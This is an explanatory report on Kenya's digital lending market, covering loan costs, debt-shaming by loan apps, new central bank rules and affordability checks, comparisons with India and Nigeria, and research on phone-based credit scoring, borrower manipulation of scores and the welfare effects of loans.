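### How digital lending went wrong in Kenya

Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari in November 2012. Within a few years, apps such as Tala and Branch were lending to Kenyans with smartphones. The apps lent their own money and took no deposits, so they did not need a licence from the central bank.

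The loans were expensive. M-Shwari's 7.5% a month comes to 90% a year, or 138% if unpaid charges are added to the debt each month. At the trader's 10% a month, the figures are 120% and 214%. These annual rates make a single one-month loan sound worse than it is, since the trader pays only KSh 100 to borrow KSh 1,000. But if she renews the loan every month for a year, she pays KSh 1,200 in charges and still owes the original KSh 1,000.

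In phone surveys that CGAP published in 2018, about half of Kenya's digital borrowers said they had repaid a loan late, and about one in eight had defaulted. Lenders reported defaulters to credit bureaus. According to widely cited figures from the time, 2.7 million Kenyans received a negative listing over three years, including at least 400,000 who owed less than $2. Some employers asked job applicants for a clean bureau certificate, so a debt of KSh 200 could keep someone from getting a job as well as a bank loan. In 2020 the central bank stopped unregulated lenders from reporting borrowers to the bureaus and ended negative listings for debts below KSh 1,000.

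Some apps also copied borrowers' contact lists. When a loan was overdue, collectors rang or messaged relatives, friends and employers to shame the borrower into paying. In 2023 Kenya's data protection regulator fined Whitepath, a loan-app company, KSh 5 million after about 150 complaints. It later fined Mulla Pride, which ran the KeCredit and Faircash apps, KSh 2.975 million over threatening calls and messages.

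Fines of this size may not deter a large lender. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, the regulator can fine a company at most KSh 5 million or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. If shaming borrowers raises a lender's income by more than 1% of turnover, the lender can pay the maximum fine once a year and still make money from the practice. The regulator can also order a company to change its practices, and victims can claim compensation, but a central bank's power to withdraw a lender's licence is a much stronger threat.

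### Kenya's lending rules

Parliament gave the central bank power over digital lenders in 2021, and further rules have followed.

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | First regulations for digital lenders | Apparently replaced by the 2026 regulations |
| 2024 | Law widened to cover other lenders that take no deposits | In force |
| 2026 | Regulations under the wider law | Published by early October and apparently in force |
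| March 2026 | Framework with a duty to check that borrowers can afford a loan | Draft |
| 2026 | Bill to cap interest on defaulted loans | Before Parliament |

Kenya's 2022 regulations responded to expensive loans, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026). Lenders now need a certificate from the data protection regulator to get a licence, the finance minister told senators, as reported in Capital Business' *Treasury moves to tame predatory digital lenders*. In 2024 Parliament replaced "digital" in the law with "non-deposit-taking" because companies and the public were confused about which lenders it covered. The central bank can suspend or revoke a lender's licence for unjustifiable loan charges or for failing to resolve a complaint, according to the law firm Spencer West's *A Refresher on the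 Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*.

The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) drafted new regulations to match the wider law. Under the draft, lenders must take reasonable steps to assess whether a customer can repay, and must give reasons when they refuse someone. They may gather only the information they reasonably need to assess, pay out and collect a loan. They may not use a customer's contact list to chase a debt or post personal details online to shame anyone. They can raise a customer's credit limit only with 30 days' notice and the customer's agreement.

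The draft keeps the ban on negative listings for outstanding debts of KSh 1,000 or less, but the ban may not protect the trader even if she borrows only KSh 1,000. If she misses the due date, she owes KSh 1,100 including the loan charge. If the charge counts towards the outstanding amount, the lender can report her.

The final regulations seem to have been in force since they were published, unless their text sets a later start date. The central bank's May 2026 impact statement explains that publishing them would revoke the 2022 regulations. In early October, Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* described them as "freshly published".

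The central bank changed some of the rules between the draft and the final version. It added a KSh 1 million fine for lenders that pay their annual fee late, and it reversed the order in which repayments reduce a debt. In the draft, a payment covered interest first, then fees, then the principal (the amount borrowed). Sitawa reports in *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans* that payments now go to the principal first and interest last, and that analysts have complained the new order is unclear.

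The order matters to anyone who repays in instalments. Suppose the trader owes KSh 1,000 plus a charge of KSh 100, and pays KSh 550. Under the draft, she would still owe KSh 550 of principal. Under the published order, she would owe KSh 450 of principal and the KSh 100 charge. The total is the same, but if the lender charges 10% on the remaining principal for another month, she pays KSh 45 under the published order instead of KSh 55.

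These regulations leave out a large part of digital credit. The 2025 draft exempts banks and microfinance banks, which have their own laws. It therefore wouldn't cover M-Shwari, a bank product, or Branch, which has become a microfinance bank. The trader could take two similar loans on the same phone under different rules.

### Caps on defaulted loans

The bill now before Parliament would limit how much a debt can grow after default. As allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes it, no lender could recover more interest than the principal outstanding when the loan officially entered default. Banks already face this limit, known as the *in duplum* rule, and the 2025 draft regulations included it for lenders that take no deposits.

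If the trader defaults on KSh 1,000 at 10% simple interest a month, the interest reaches the cap of KSh 1,000 after ten months. From then on she owes at most KSh 2,000 plus the cost of recovering the debt. The committee chair responsible for the bill says the cap covers fees and penalties as well as interest, which would prevent a lender from avoiding it by renaming its charges.

The cap would not help a borrower who never defaults. If the trader repays KSh 1,100 each month and immediately borrows KSh 1,000 again, her charges for the year exceed the principal, but no single loan reaches the limit. The cap's effect also depends on the date of default, which the 2025 draft let lenders set in the loan agreement, whereas the bill would have the central bank issue guidelines.

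### A growing market

Digital lending in Kenya has kept growing. The country had 252 licensed digital lenders in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, and 281 by 1 October, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The central bank has received more than 900 applications since 2022. Outstanding digital loans reached KSh 153.8 billion (about $1.18 billion) in June 2026, double the amount a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

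The central bank's other figures, KSh 150.56 billion by May and KSh 165.1 billion by August, probably also describe outstanding loans, although news reports say licensed lenders had "issued" these amounts. The June figure for outstanding loans falls between the two. Running totals since 2022 should be many times the amount outstanding, because most of the loans are short.

Some of the growth may come from existing lenders entering the statistics when they get a licence. The sector also still lends relatively little. In December 2025 it accounted for 2.4% of the credit advanced by banks, microfinance banks and digital lenders, though this excludes the banks' own phone loans. The average loan that month was KSh 16,341, up 17.4% in a year, and people were increasingly borrowing for food and school fees, according to Business Daily. The same newspaper reported in July that complaints about digital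 lenders had risen fivefold. Lenders may be behaving worse, or more borrowers may now know where to complain.

TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* cites central bank figures showing default rates of more than 80% on loans below KSh 1,000 and about 69% on loans of KSh 1,000 to 5,000. No lender charging 10% could survive for long if borrowers never repaid four out of five loans. The figures may describe the loans on lenders' books at one moment, where bad loans stay while good ones are repaid and removed after a month. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month, ten of the borrowers never repay, and it never writes off a debt. After a year, it has 100 current loans and 110 bad ones. Its books show a default rate of 52%, although only 10% of its borrowers default.

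Lenders also often start new customers on very small loans to find out who repays, so they expect high losses on these loans. Even so, rates this high suggest that lenders are giving many small loans to people who can't or won't repay on time.

### A duty to check that borrowers can repay

In March 2026 seven Kenyan regulators proposed rules for the whole financial sector, including banks. The consultation closed on 28 April, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the regulators as still processing the responses. The Central Bank of Kenya's *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework for Kenya (Draft)* (2026) repeats the bans on shaming and on using contacts to collect debts. It would also require lenders to offer borrowers in difficulty help such as more time, a lower interest rate or partial forgiveness before taking action against them.

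Under the proposed rules, before a lender uses an algorithm on its platform, it must assess how the algorithm could harm customers, find out how it works, and test and document it. The lender must also tell customers which features use algorithms to make decisions. The results must be "objective and consistent", though an algorithm can meet that standard and still be wrong, for example by treating every shared phone as a sign of fraud.

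The most disputed proposal would require lenders to make "a reasonable assessment", before lending, that a customer can repay "without financial hardship". They would need "appropriately reliable information" about the customer's income, expenses and existing debts, and would have to document the result. TechCabal reports that lenders currently raise customers' limits when they repay, without fully checking whether those customers can manage a larger debt.

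Someone who can repay only by skipping meals would fail this test. The duty therefore rules out some loans that would be repaid but wouldn't benefit the borrower, without requiring the lender to estimate the loan's causal effect.

The trader has no payslip, so the result depends on which information counts as reliable. Suppose she wants to borrow KSh 1,000 for school fees and must repay KSh 1,100 next month. The table uses invented figures to compare what a lender could learn from her M-Pesa messages with her real finances for that month.

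| KSh | From M-Pesa messages | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Income after buying stock | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Household spending | 5,500 | 20,000 |
| Payments to the savings group | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repayment to her brother | 0 | 1,500 |
| Left over | −1,500 | 500 |

A lender that relies on the messages would refuse her. That happens to be the right decision this month, because she has only KSh 500 to spare. But next month she owes her brother nothing and has KSh 2,000 left over, enough to repay the loan, while the messages still show a shortfall. A lender that relies on her good repayment history would approve her in both months, which would be a mistake this month.

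Asking her would help, and the 2025 draft regulations require customers to tell lenders how much they owe. But she may leave her brother out if mentioning him could lead the lender to refuse the loan. The lender should also ask what the loan is for. If she borrows for stock she will sell for KSh 1,300, the sale covers the repayment, even in the month when she has little to spare.

Regulators could accept a short spoken declaration for small loans and ask for more evidence for large ones. This would fit the general approach of the draft framework, which says elsewhere that "appropriate and proportionate" steps take account of a product's complexity and its risks to customers. Borrowers could exaggerate in a declaration, but strict document requirements would shut out most of the informal economy.

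Cost is another obstacle. At 10% a month, a KSh 500 loan earns KSh 50 and a KSh 100,000 loan earns KSh 10,000. A KSh 100 check would cost twice what the smaller loan earns, but only 1% of what the larger one earns. TechCabal's *Kenya will make small loans harder to justify* (2026) argues that lenders such as Tala and Zenka would be under the most pressure, and that some may merge, leave or move to larger loans. Lenders could reduce the cost by using one check for several loans, but the trader's finances can change from month to month.

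Strict checks could also worsen the missing-labels problem, because lenders that must first prove a borrower can afford a loan can no longer use very small loans to find out whether people with no history will repay.

### How much data a lender needs

Affordability checks are in tension with another limit, data minimisation, which means collecting only the data needed for a purpose. To confirm that the trader can repay without hardship, a lender has to know more about her spending and debts. The 2025 draft allows lenders to collect whatever they "reasonably" require for credit appraisal, and an affordability duty would let them reasonably claim to need more.

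Lenders may need less data than they collect to predict repayment. In a Rwandan study, airtime records alone predicted repayment about as well as a wider set of data. If a Kenyan lender got the same result, it would struggle to justify copying customers' messages to score them for repayment. Björkegren and Grissen's models also predicted repayment without the content of messages or the identities of people's contacts.

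Regulators could make the principle enforceable by asking lenders to report the AUC of their models with and without each source of data. If removing text messages lowers the AUC from 0.64 to 0.63, the lender has a weak case for reading them. But regulators should also check the result for different groups, because M-Pesa messages might improve predictions only a little for most customers but a lot for traders who rarely buy airtime.

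Collecting less data doesn't always prevent sensitive inferences. Togo's programme estimated poverty from phone use alone, and a lender could use the same inference to find people desperate enough to accept an expensive loan. Limits on data therefore work best alongside limits on what a lender may do with its predictions. Supporters of a complete ban on some data can reply that regulators find it easier to check which files an app reads than what a lender infers from them. Google has taken this approach since 2023 by barring personal-loan apps in its Play store from reading contacts and photos. The ban stops an app from collecting a contact list, while a fine comes only after the lender has messaged the borrower's relatives.

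### Rules in India and Nigeria

India strictly limits lenders' access to phone data and requires them to record a borrower's circumstances. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Lending Directions* (2025), which brought together rules dating from 2022, loan apps may not read contact lists, call logs or media files. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer who consents. Before making a loan, lenders must record details such as the customer's age, occupation and income, so that auditors can check how they judged the customer's creditworthiness.

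The Reserve Bank's *Regulatory Framework for Microfinance Loans* (2022) also sets out how to judge affordability without payslips. It covers unsecured loans to households that earn up to 300,000 rupees a year, and it caps a household's monthly repayments on all its loans at half its monthly income. Lenders can start from the income a household reports and compare it with the household's spending, its living conditions and what neighbours or other references say.

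On the trader's KSh 24,000 a month, this rule would allow repayments of up to KSh 12,000, far more than she can afford after household spending. A limit based on income alone is easy to apply but does not account for income that is already committed. The method also suits lenders whose staff visit borrowers, and consulting neighbours could expose debts that Kenya's rules are meant to keep private. The method did not prevent a sharp rise in overdue microfinance loans in India in 2024 and 2025.

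In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission took the lead instead of the central bank. Its 2025 regulations on digital consumer lending allow it to fine companies up to 100 million naira (about $65,000 at the time) or 1% of turnover, and to bar directors for up to five years. The threat of being barred may matter more than the fine, because a company can treat a fine as a business cost.

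Nigeria also bans automatic lending, in which a company pays out a loan that the customer hasn't specifically requested. A lender may still predict that the trader will run short of money on Friday, but it can't send her a loan unless she asks for one. This rule limits the use of an inference without requiring a regulator to inspect the model.

### Whether limits push borrowers to costlier lenders

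Critics reply that refusing someone a loan doesn't remove their need for money. TechCabal argues that stricter checks would reduce access most for people with informal incomes, and that informal lenders would meet part of the unmet demand. It offers no data on how many borrowers would switch or what they would pay. The Kenyan duty has not taken effect, so the best evidence comes from other restrictions.

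Kenya tried one such restriction in 2016, when it capped the interest rates banks could charge. It repealed the cap three years later. In *Do Interest Rate Controls Work?* (2019), Alper and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found that bank lending to small businesses collapsed, the opposite of what lawmakers wanted. A rate cap makes risky borrowers unprofitable, and an affordability check could do the same to people who take small loans if it costs more than those loans earn.

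Some borrowers do turn to poor substitutes when payday lending is restricted. Zinman (2010), in *Restricting Consumer Credit Access*, compared payday-loan customers in Oregon, which had capped the cost of these short-term loans, with those in neighbouring Washington, which had not. People in Oregon borrowed less from payday lenders, but many overdrew their bank accounts or paid bills late instead, and their finances were more likely to get worse.

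British evidence, by contrast, supports limits on lending. The Financial Conduct Authority capped the cost of payday loans in 2015 and reviewed the results in 2017. It found no evidence that people who had been refused loans were more likely to go to illegal lenders, and 63% of them thought they were better off without the loan. However, they may not have known how they would have fared with it. Britain also has a stronger welfare system than Kenya, so the findings may not apply there.

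A sudden halt to lending can harm people who never borrowed. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh halted microfinance in 2010 after reports of abusive collection and suicides, and lenders that lost money there also cut their lending in other states. Breza and Kinnan (2021), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, found that wages and household spending fell in the districts that lost the most credit. The economist Milford Bateman has warned that Kenya could repeat the crisis if new checks drive lenders out and leave over-indebted borrowers stranded, TechCabal reports. But TechCabal also points out that Kenya's regulators want to change how companies lend, not shut lending down as Andhra Pradesh did.

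Informal credit can cost less than a loan from an app. The trader's brother may charge her nothing, although asking him again may strain their relationship. A moneylender may charge more than an app, and an unlicensed app may be worse than either. Business Daily reported in July 2026 that unlicensed digital lenders had lost the right to pursue unpaid loans. That should discourage some of them from lending, but those that continue will have more reason to rely on threats and shame.

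Some limits are also more likely than others to reduce access to credit. A ban on messaging a borrower's relatives doesn't raise the cost of assessing her, though it may make some debts harder to collect. An affordability check adds a cost to every loan, and that cost is greatest relative to the size of the loan when the loan is small. Kenya's regulators could measure the effect by first requiring checks only for loans above a certain size, then following applicants just above and below the cut-off to see who borrowed elsewhere and at what price.

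## Does the same record mean the same thing in different lives?

Supporters of phone-based lending and those who want to limit it agree that thin records mislead lenders, but they disagree about how to fix this. Collecting more data can prevent most misreadings if a record means the same thing whoever leaves it. But if its meaning depends on how a person lives, more of the same data will only make the lender more confident in a wrong answer. A new SIM card, for example, may belong to a teenager with a first phone, a trader who lost the old card, or someone avoiding a debt.

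### Noisier scores in the United States

The best evidence that more data would help comes from American credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the records of 50 million people to test how well a common credit score predicts default among mortgage applicants. Because people who are refused a mortgage can't default on it, they checked whether applicants, including those refused, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years.

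The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. (Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) gives the second gap as about 10% for the poorest fifth, but the paper's own cut-off is a quarter.)

The gap could arise because a model learns mostly from the majority and misreads everyone else. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built models from up to 219 facts in people's credit files. They trained a separate model for each group, and also a shared model that gave each group equal weight. Neither approach narrowed the gap much. The separate models also used similar facts in similar ways, which suggests that a given entry in an American credit file means much the same thing in different groups.

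Differences in the files themselves were a bigger problem and explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people who had held only one or two accounts and 0.85 for those who had held 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have held only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict.

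A lender can draw different conclusions from the same credit score if scores are noisier for some applicants, even when the entries behind them mean the same thing. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines an applicant's score with the average for their group, much as the pooling formula combined the Nairobi trader's answers with those of other traders. They estimate that the noise in scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose two applicants each score one point above their group's average, and true creditworthiness has a variance of 1 within each group. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 for the first applicant, the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8 and judges that applicant to be 0.8 points above average. If the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for the second, its variance is 0.25 × 2.2², or 1.21, so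 the weight is 0.45 and the lender judges that applicant to be 0.45 points above average. If the groups have the same average and the lender approves people it judges to be at least 0.6 points above it, the lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, even though their scores are the same.

In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise across groups raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the more precise scores also identified applicants whom the lender should have refused.

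These results favour gathering better data over adjusting the model, since no formula can recover facts missing from a file. But the choice of data matters. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, and the gap in accuracy stayed the same. When they removed everything except the credit score from the simulated lender's decision, wrongful refusals became more unequal, so the other information had been helping disadvantaged applicants. More data may not close the gap completely. It was largest among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because unstable incomes make a first default harder to foresee.

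### How Nairobi lenders decide what a record means

American credit bureaus collect standard facts about formal debts, but a Nairobi lender starts with text messages that someone has to interpret. Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had spent four hours reading transactions to work out how people earned and spent their money. Another team labelled 50,000 text messages for a Silicon Valley start-up and used local knowledge to suggest extra categories, such as food and sports betting.

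A new lender has no repayment data to show which of these categories matter, so it begins with a scorecard based on what one consultant called "expert guesswork". The start-up, for example, wrongly assumed that people with a high turnover would repay. Once enough loans have fallen due, data scientists test hundreds of possible features against repayment and usually keep fewer than 20.

Lenders generally count betting as a sign of risk, but many young Kenyans bet. A start-up told researchers that it had found another feature that let it account for betting without distorting its results. If so, the same bet means different things depending on the rest of a person's record, and the right extra data can show which meaning applies. But the start-up kept the feature secret, so outsiders can't check its claim.

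Practitioners also disagree about how well their models work. They measure performance with the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC, minus 1. A data scientist at one bank considered a Gini of 0.6 (an AUC of 0.8) good for existing customers and 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) decent for new ones. An AUC of 0.65 is close to the result from phone records in South America.

A product lead at another bank complained that scorecards with a Gini of 0.8 or more still led to default rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that the true Gini was much lower. That may be right, but a high Gini is also compatible with many defaults, because it measures only how well a score ranks people. A lender that approves everyone will have the same default rate however good its ranking is. The product lead also said that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers default, and that lenders use their good customers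 to cover the losses. This gives lenders a reason to reduce defaults, but much less reason to find out which of the people they refused would have repaid.

### The Hustler Fund

In November 2022, Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund, which lends by phone to people whom banks tend to exclude. The smallest credit limit for new borrowers is KSh 500, repayable in 14 days. An engineering manager at a large phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing credit scores had excluded most of the population, so the fund's designers ignored betting and account turnover, which lenders usually treat as warning signs. The president also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus.

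The Kenya Human Rights Commission reported in 2025 that the fund's default rate had reached 68.3%, and called on the government to scrap the fund. The engineering manager put repayment at well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. A senior official defended the fund as a way to correct a market failure, and said that 5 million of its 26 million borrowers were repaying "really well".

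We can't tell from the fund's losses whether betting and turnover were useful signals, because the fund also lent to different people, removed a major penalty for default and began as a political promise. But the losses do suggest a problem with using records from one loan to judge another. If the trader repaid M-Shwari on time because she feared a bad listing, her record there may be a poor guide to whether she'd repay a fund that lists nobody.

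### Shared phones and missing women

A record of a shared phone can mean different things in different places. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants are fraudsters, and 80% of fraudsters apply on a phone that someone else has used to borrow. The table applies these invented figures to two neighbourhoods with 1,000 applicants each.

| | 5% of honest applicants share a phone | 40% of honest applicants share a phone |
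|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters with a shared phone | 40 | 40 |
| Honest applicants with a shared phone | 48 | 380 |
| Chance that someone with a shared phone is a fraudster | 46% | 10% |

If a lender learned from the first neighbourhood to refuse people with shared phones and applied that rule in the second, it would be wrong about nine out of ten of the people it refused there. More data from the first neighbourhood would not reveal the mistake. The lender needs to know how common sharing is where the trader lives, or ask her who else uses the phone.

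A phone company's records are similarly ambiguous, since people who share an account also share a score. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017), an earlier version of Björkegren and Grissen's study, adds that the owner's choice of whom to share with may also help predict repayment. People can also have accounts with several networks to get cheaper calls, so each company has only part of their record.

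Women are more likely to be missing from these records because fewer of them own phones, as in rural Togo. If a woman makes her calls on her husband's phone, they become part of his record and she has none. The 2017 paper found roughly similar accuracy for women and men, and for people inside and outside the capital, though with wide margins of error. But it could test only women who had their own accounts. Even if a score is equally accurate for the men and women in a dataset, a lender that requires a score can still exclude far more women.

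### Borrowers who change their records

Records also change meaning when borrowers learn how lenders use them. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Kenyan borrowers changed SIM cards or took out one digital loan to repay another. Suppose the trader owes one app KSh 1,100 and repays it with a loan from a second app. The first app records a perfect repayment and may raise her limit, just as it would if she had repaid from her sales. But she still owes KSh 1,100, and at 10% interest a month, that will grow to KSh 1,210 in a month. More data does help in this case, because a lender that reads all her messages could find the second loan, unless she took it out on another SIM.

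A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that customers had learned to move money through their accounts to raise their credit limits. The bank now bases 85% of its score on credit bureau data and 15% on its own data. This makes the score harder to manipulate, but most of it now depends on a credit bureau file that a trader may not have.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this kind of behaviour in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that, for about 16 weeks, tracked how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead.

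In some weeks the app paid nothing for changes in behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example KSh 3 for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change it. In the final stage it offered up to KSh 1,000 to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers told some participants only which type to resemble, and showed others the exact formula and a calculator.

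Their method starts from a simple model of how people respond:

$$x_i^* = x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$$

Here $x_i$ is how person $i$ normally uses the phone, $\beta$ is what the formula pays for each extra call or text, and $C_i$ is how costly it is for that person to change. The result, $x_i^*$, is how they use the phone once they know the formula. An ordinary regression chooses the $\beta$ that best fits normal behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method chooses the one that best fits behaviour after people have responded:

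$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i-\beta_0-\beta'\left(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right]^2$$

$N$ is the number of people, $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, $\beta_0$ is a fixed payment, and $\beta'$ multiplies each behaviour by its rate and adds up the results.

High earners in the study sent fewer texts, so the standard formula deducted 0.395 US cents for each text. The estimated cost of changing this behaviour was 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical person would send 0.395 ÷ 0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which would reduce texts by about 3 a week. Calls were harder to change, with a cost of 0.591, so the robust formula lowered their rate only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

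If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, a lender could subtract the change and lose no accuracy, but some people find changing much easier than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability could change their behaviour 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. Once people know the formula, two identical records may therefore belong to a high earner and to someone who is good at imitating high earners.

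The table shows the typical error in the app's payments, averaged over three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard formula to a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 8%. The researchers treat this 8% as an upper limit on the error added by disclosure, because secret formulas can leak. The robust formula's own error was still 13% higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret.

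The experiment weakens lenders' claim that they must keep their scoring rules secret, but it doesn't show how much they would lose by disclosing them. The app predicted income badly to begin with, as phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in people's incomes. Changes in behaviour were also too noisy to measure precisely: participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, but neither change was statistically significant. Borrowers who need a loan may also try harder to change their scores than people playing for a small payment.

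A lender might not need an experiment to find out which behaviours are easy to change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), an updated version of the study, uses people's answers to hypothetical questions to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. A formula based on these answers achieved about four-fifths of the predicted reduction in error that the experimental estimates did when the target was income, but none of it when the target was intelligence.

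### Records that lose their meaning over time

Even if nobody tries to influence a score, people change how they use their phones, so a model trained on old behaviour becomes less accurate. Engineers call this drift, and it is why an out-of-date model was little help in choosing aid recipients in Togo.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model. One large Kenyan bank updates its models every month, according to Mwesigwa and colleagues. The start-up does so less regularly and relies more on its understanding of borrowers' psychology. Retraining depends on the latest data showing what records will mean next month, and they may not if borrowers are responding to the model itself.

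Björkegren and colleagues illustrated the danger with a simulation designed to make standard methods fail. A standard model's average squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 when people began to respond to it. Retraining once cut the error to 626, and retraining again cut it to 8.4. The robust method, which was given information in advance about how easily people could change, had an error of 1.9 from the start. When the standard model was trained only on the most recent round, it kept alternating between two bad rules. Real lenders also have to wait for loans to fall due, so a model for one-year loans is always trained on people who borrowed at least a year ago.

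### Moving a model to another country

Lenders entering a new country have no local repayments to learn from. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calls Björkegren and Grissen's approach "directly portable" to East Africa, where digital lenders can get the same kind of phone data. The method is plausibly portable, since a lender can apply it to local loans, but that doesn't mean a model already trained on another country's borrowers would work there.

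Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* describes the harder case, in which a lender has no examples of repayment in the new country and no data on what borrowers there will be like. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Speakman and colleagues launched a phone-based loan in one East African country using data from another with an established digital lending market.

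"Covariate shift" means that the mix of people changes but the link between their records and repayment does not. In that case, a lender can correct for the change by giving more weight to earlier borrowers who resemble the new ones. Suppose that in the old country 80% of borrowers buy airtime every day and 10% of them default, while the other 20% buy it occasionally and 30% default. The overall default rate is 14%. In the new country only 40% buy airtime every day, so the lender expects a default rate of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%.

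But perhaps people in the new country buy airtime irregularly because they split their calls between two networks, and only 12% of these irregular buyers default. The true default rate would then be about 11%, and the lender would refuse or overcharge many reliable borrowers. Millions more phone records from the new country would describe the mix of people more exactly but wouldn't correct this error. The lender could discover it only from repayments or from someone who knows why people there buy airtime as they do.

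### How to find out

A lender could test this by giving small loans to a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, and comparing default rates among people who have the same score but live differently. For example, it could compare people who share a phone with people who don't, or women with men. Stanford HAI reports that Blattner has suggested a similar experiment, in which banks lend to people with low scores and see who repays. If default rates differ between the groups, the lender can add more data of the same kind and check whether the difference shrinks. If it shrinks only when the lender adds a new kind of information, such as who else uses the phone, then the record lacked context.

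Such a test wouldn't have to cost much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 20% and 30%, a lender would need about 290 borrowers in each group. With loans of KSh 1,000, defaults would cost it about KSh 145,000, or $1,100. It would have to repeat the test at several score levels. It would also have to lend on its usual terms, because the Hustler Fund's experience suggests that borrowers may behave differently when default has no penalty. To limit the harm to borrowers, it could forgive unpaid debts afterwards, as long as they didn't expect it to.

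To test whether a model works in another country, researchers need the same kinds of data from both places. Blumenstock (2018) matched phone records to survey answers in Rwanda and Afghanistan, so researchers can assemble such data even in difficult conditions. For lending, they would need to match phone records to repayments in both countries, train a model in each and test it in the other.

Women without phones would be missing from any sample a lender drew from its own applicants. Researchers would have to recruit these women in person and lend to them in cash to find out whether having no record predicts repayment.

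## Do borrowing and repaying show that a loan helped?

When the Nairobi trader repays a loan and takes out another, her lender will probably count her as a satisfied customer. Lenders argue that nobody makes people come back, and that customers who gain nothing from a loan stop borrowing. Critics reply that a borrower would leave the same record if she had run out of other options and repaid because she was afraid of losing access to the next loan. A lender's data can't settle this because they don't show how she would have managed without the loan, so researchers have compared people who could borrow with similar people who couldn't.

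### A randomised trial in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial that researchers used to test welfare scores was also the first randomised trial of how digital loans affect borrowers' welfare. The lender was Branch, according to Robinson and colleagues. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) followed 46,937 people who installed the lender's app between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved a random half of them regardless of credit score, and also randomly varied the size of the first loan, from about $3 to $36. Most loans ran for 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month, or 195% to 287% a year.

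The researchers texted everyone an invitation to a phone survey and analysed answers from 1,618 people, about 3% of the total, who were surveyed roughly three months after signing up. Among applicants with low credit scores, approval raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression. Income, spending, savings and the ability to cope with shocks did not change detectably, and people offered larger first loans felt no better than those offered smaller ones.

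The gain in well-being is surprisingly large. Cash-transfer programmes give people more than ten times as much money as the trial led these applicants to borrow, yet they improve mental health by an average of only 0.105 standard deviations. Approval raised the share of low-scoring applicants with a loan by just 37 percentage points. If only those extra borrowers benefited, they must have gained about 0.76 standard deviations on average. The researchers suggest that people may also feel better for knowing they can borrow again. The timing of the interviews may also have increased the measured gain, because borrowers had received the money but still owed 46% of it when interviewers phoned them.

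The lender ran the trial and supplied the loan records, while outside funders, including the Gates Foundation, paid for the research. The 2025 journal version by Björkegren and colleagues reaches the same conclusions.

### Borrowers near a cut-off in Kenya and Malawi

M-Shwari gives every new customer a credit score and lends straight away only to those above a fixed cut-off. Customers never see their scores, so people just above the cut-off should be much like people just below it, except that they can borrow. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) compares these two groups to estimate the loans' effects. The bank behind M-Shwari drew a sample of 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. The researchers reached 4,136 of them by phone between 18 months and two years later.

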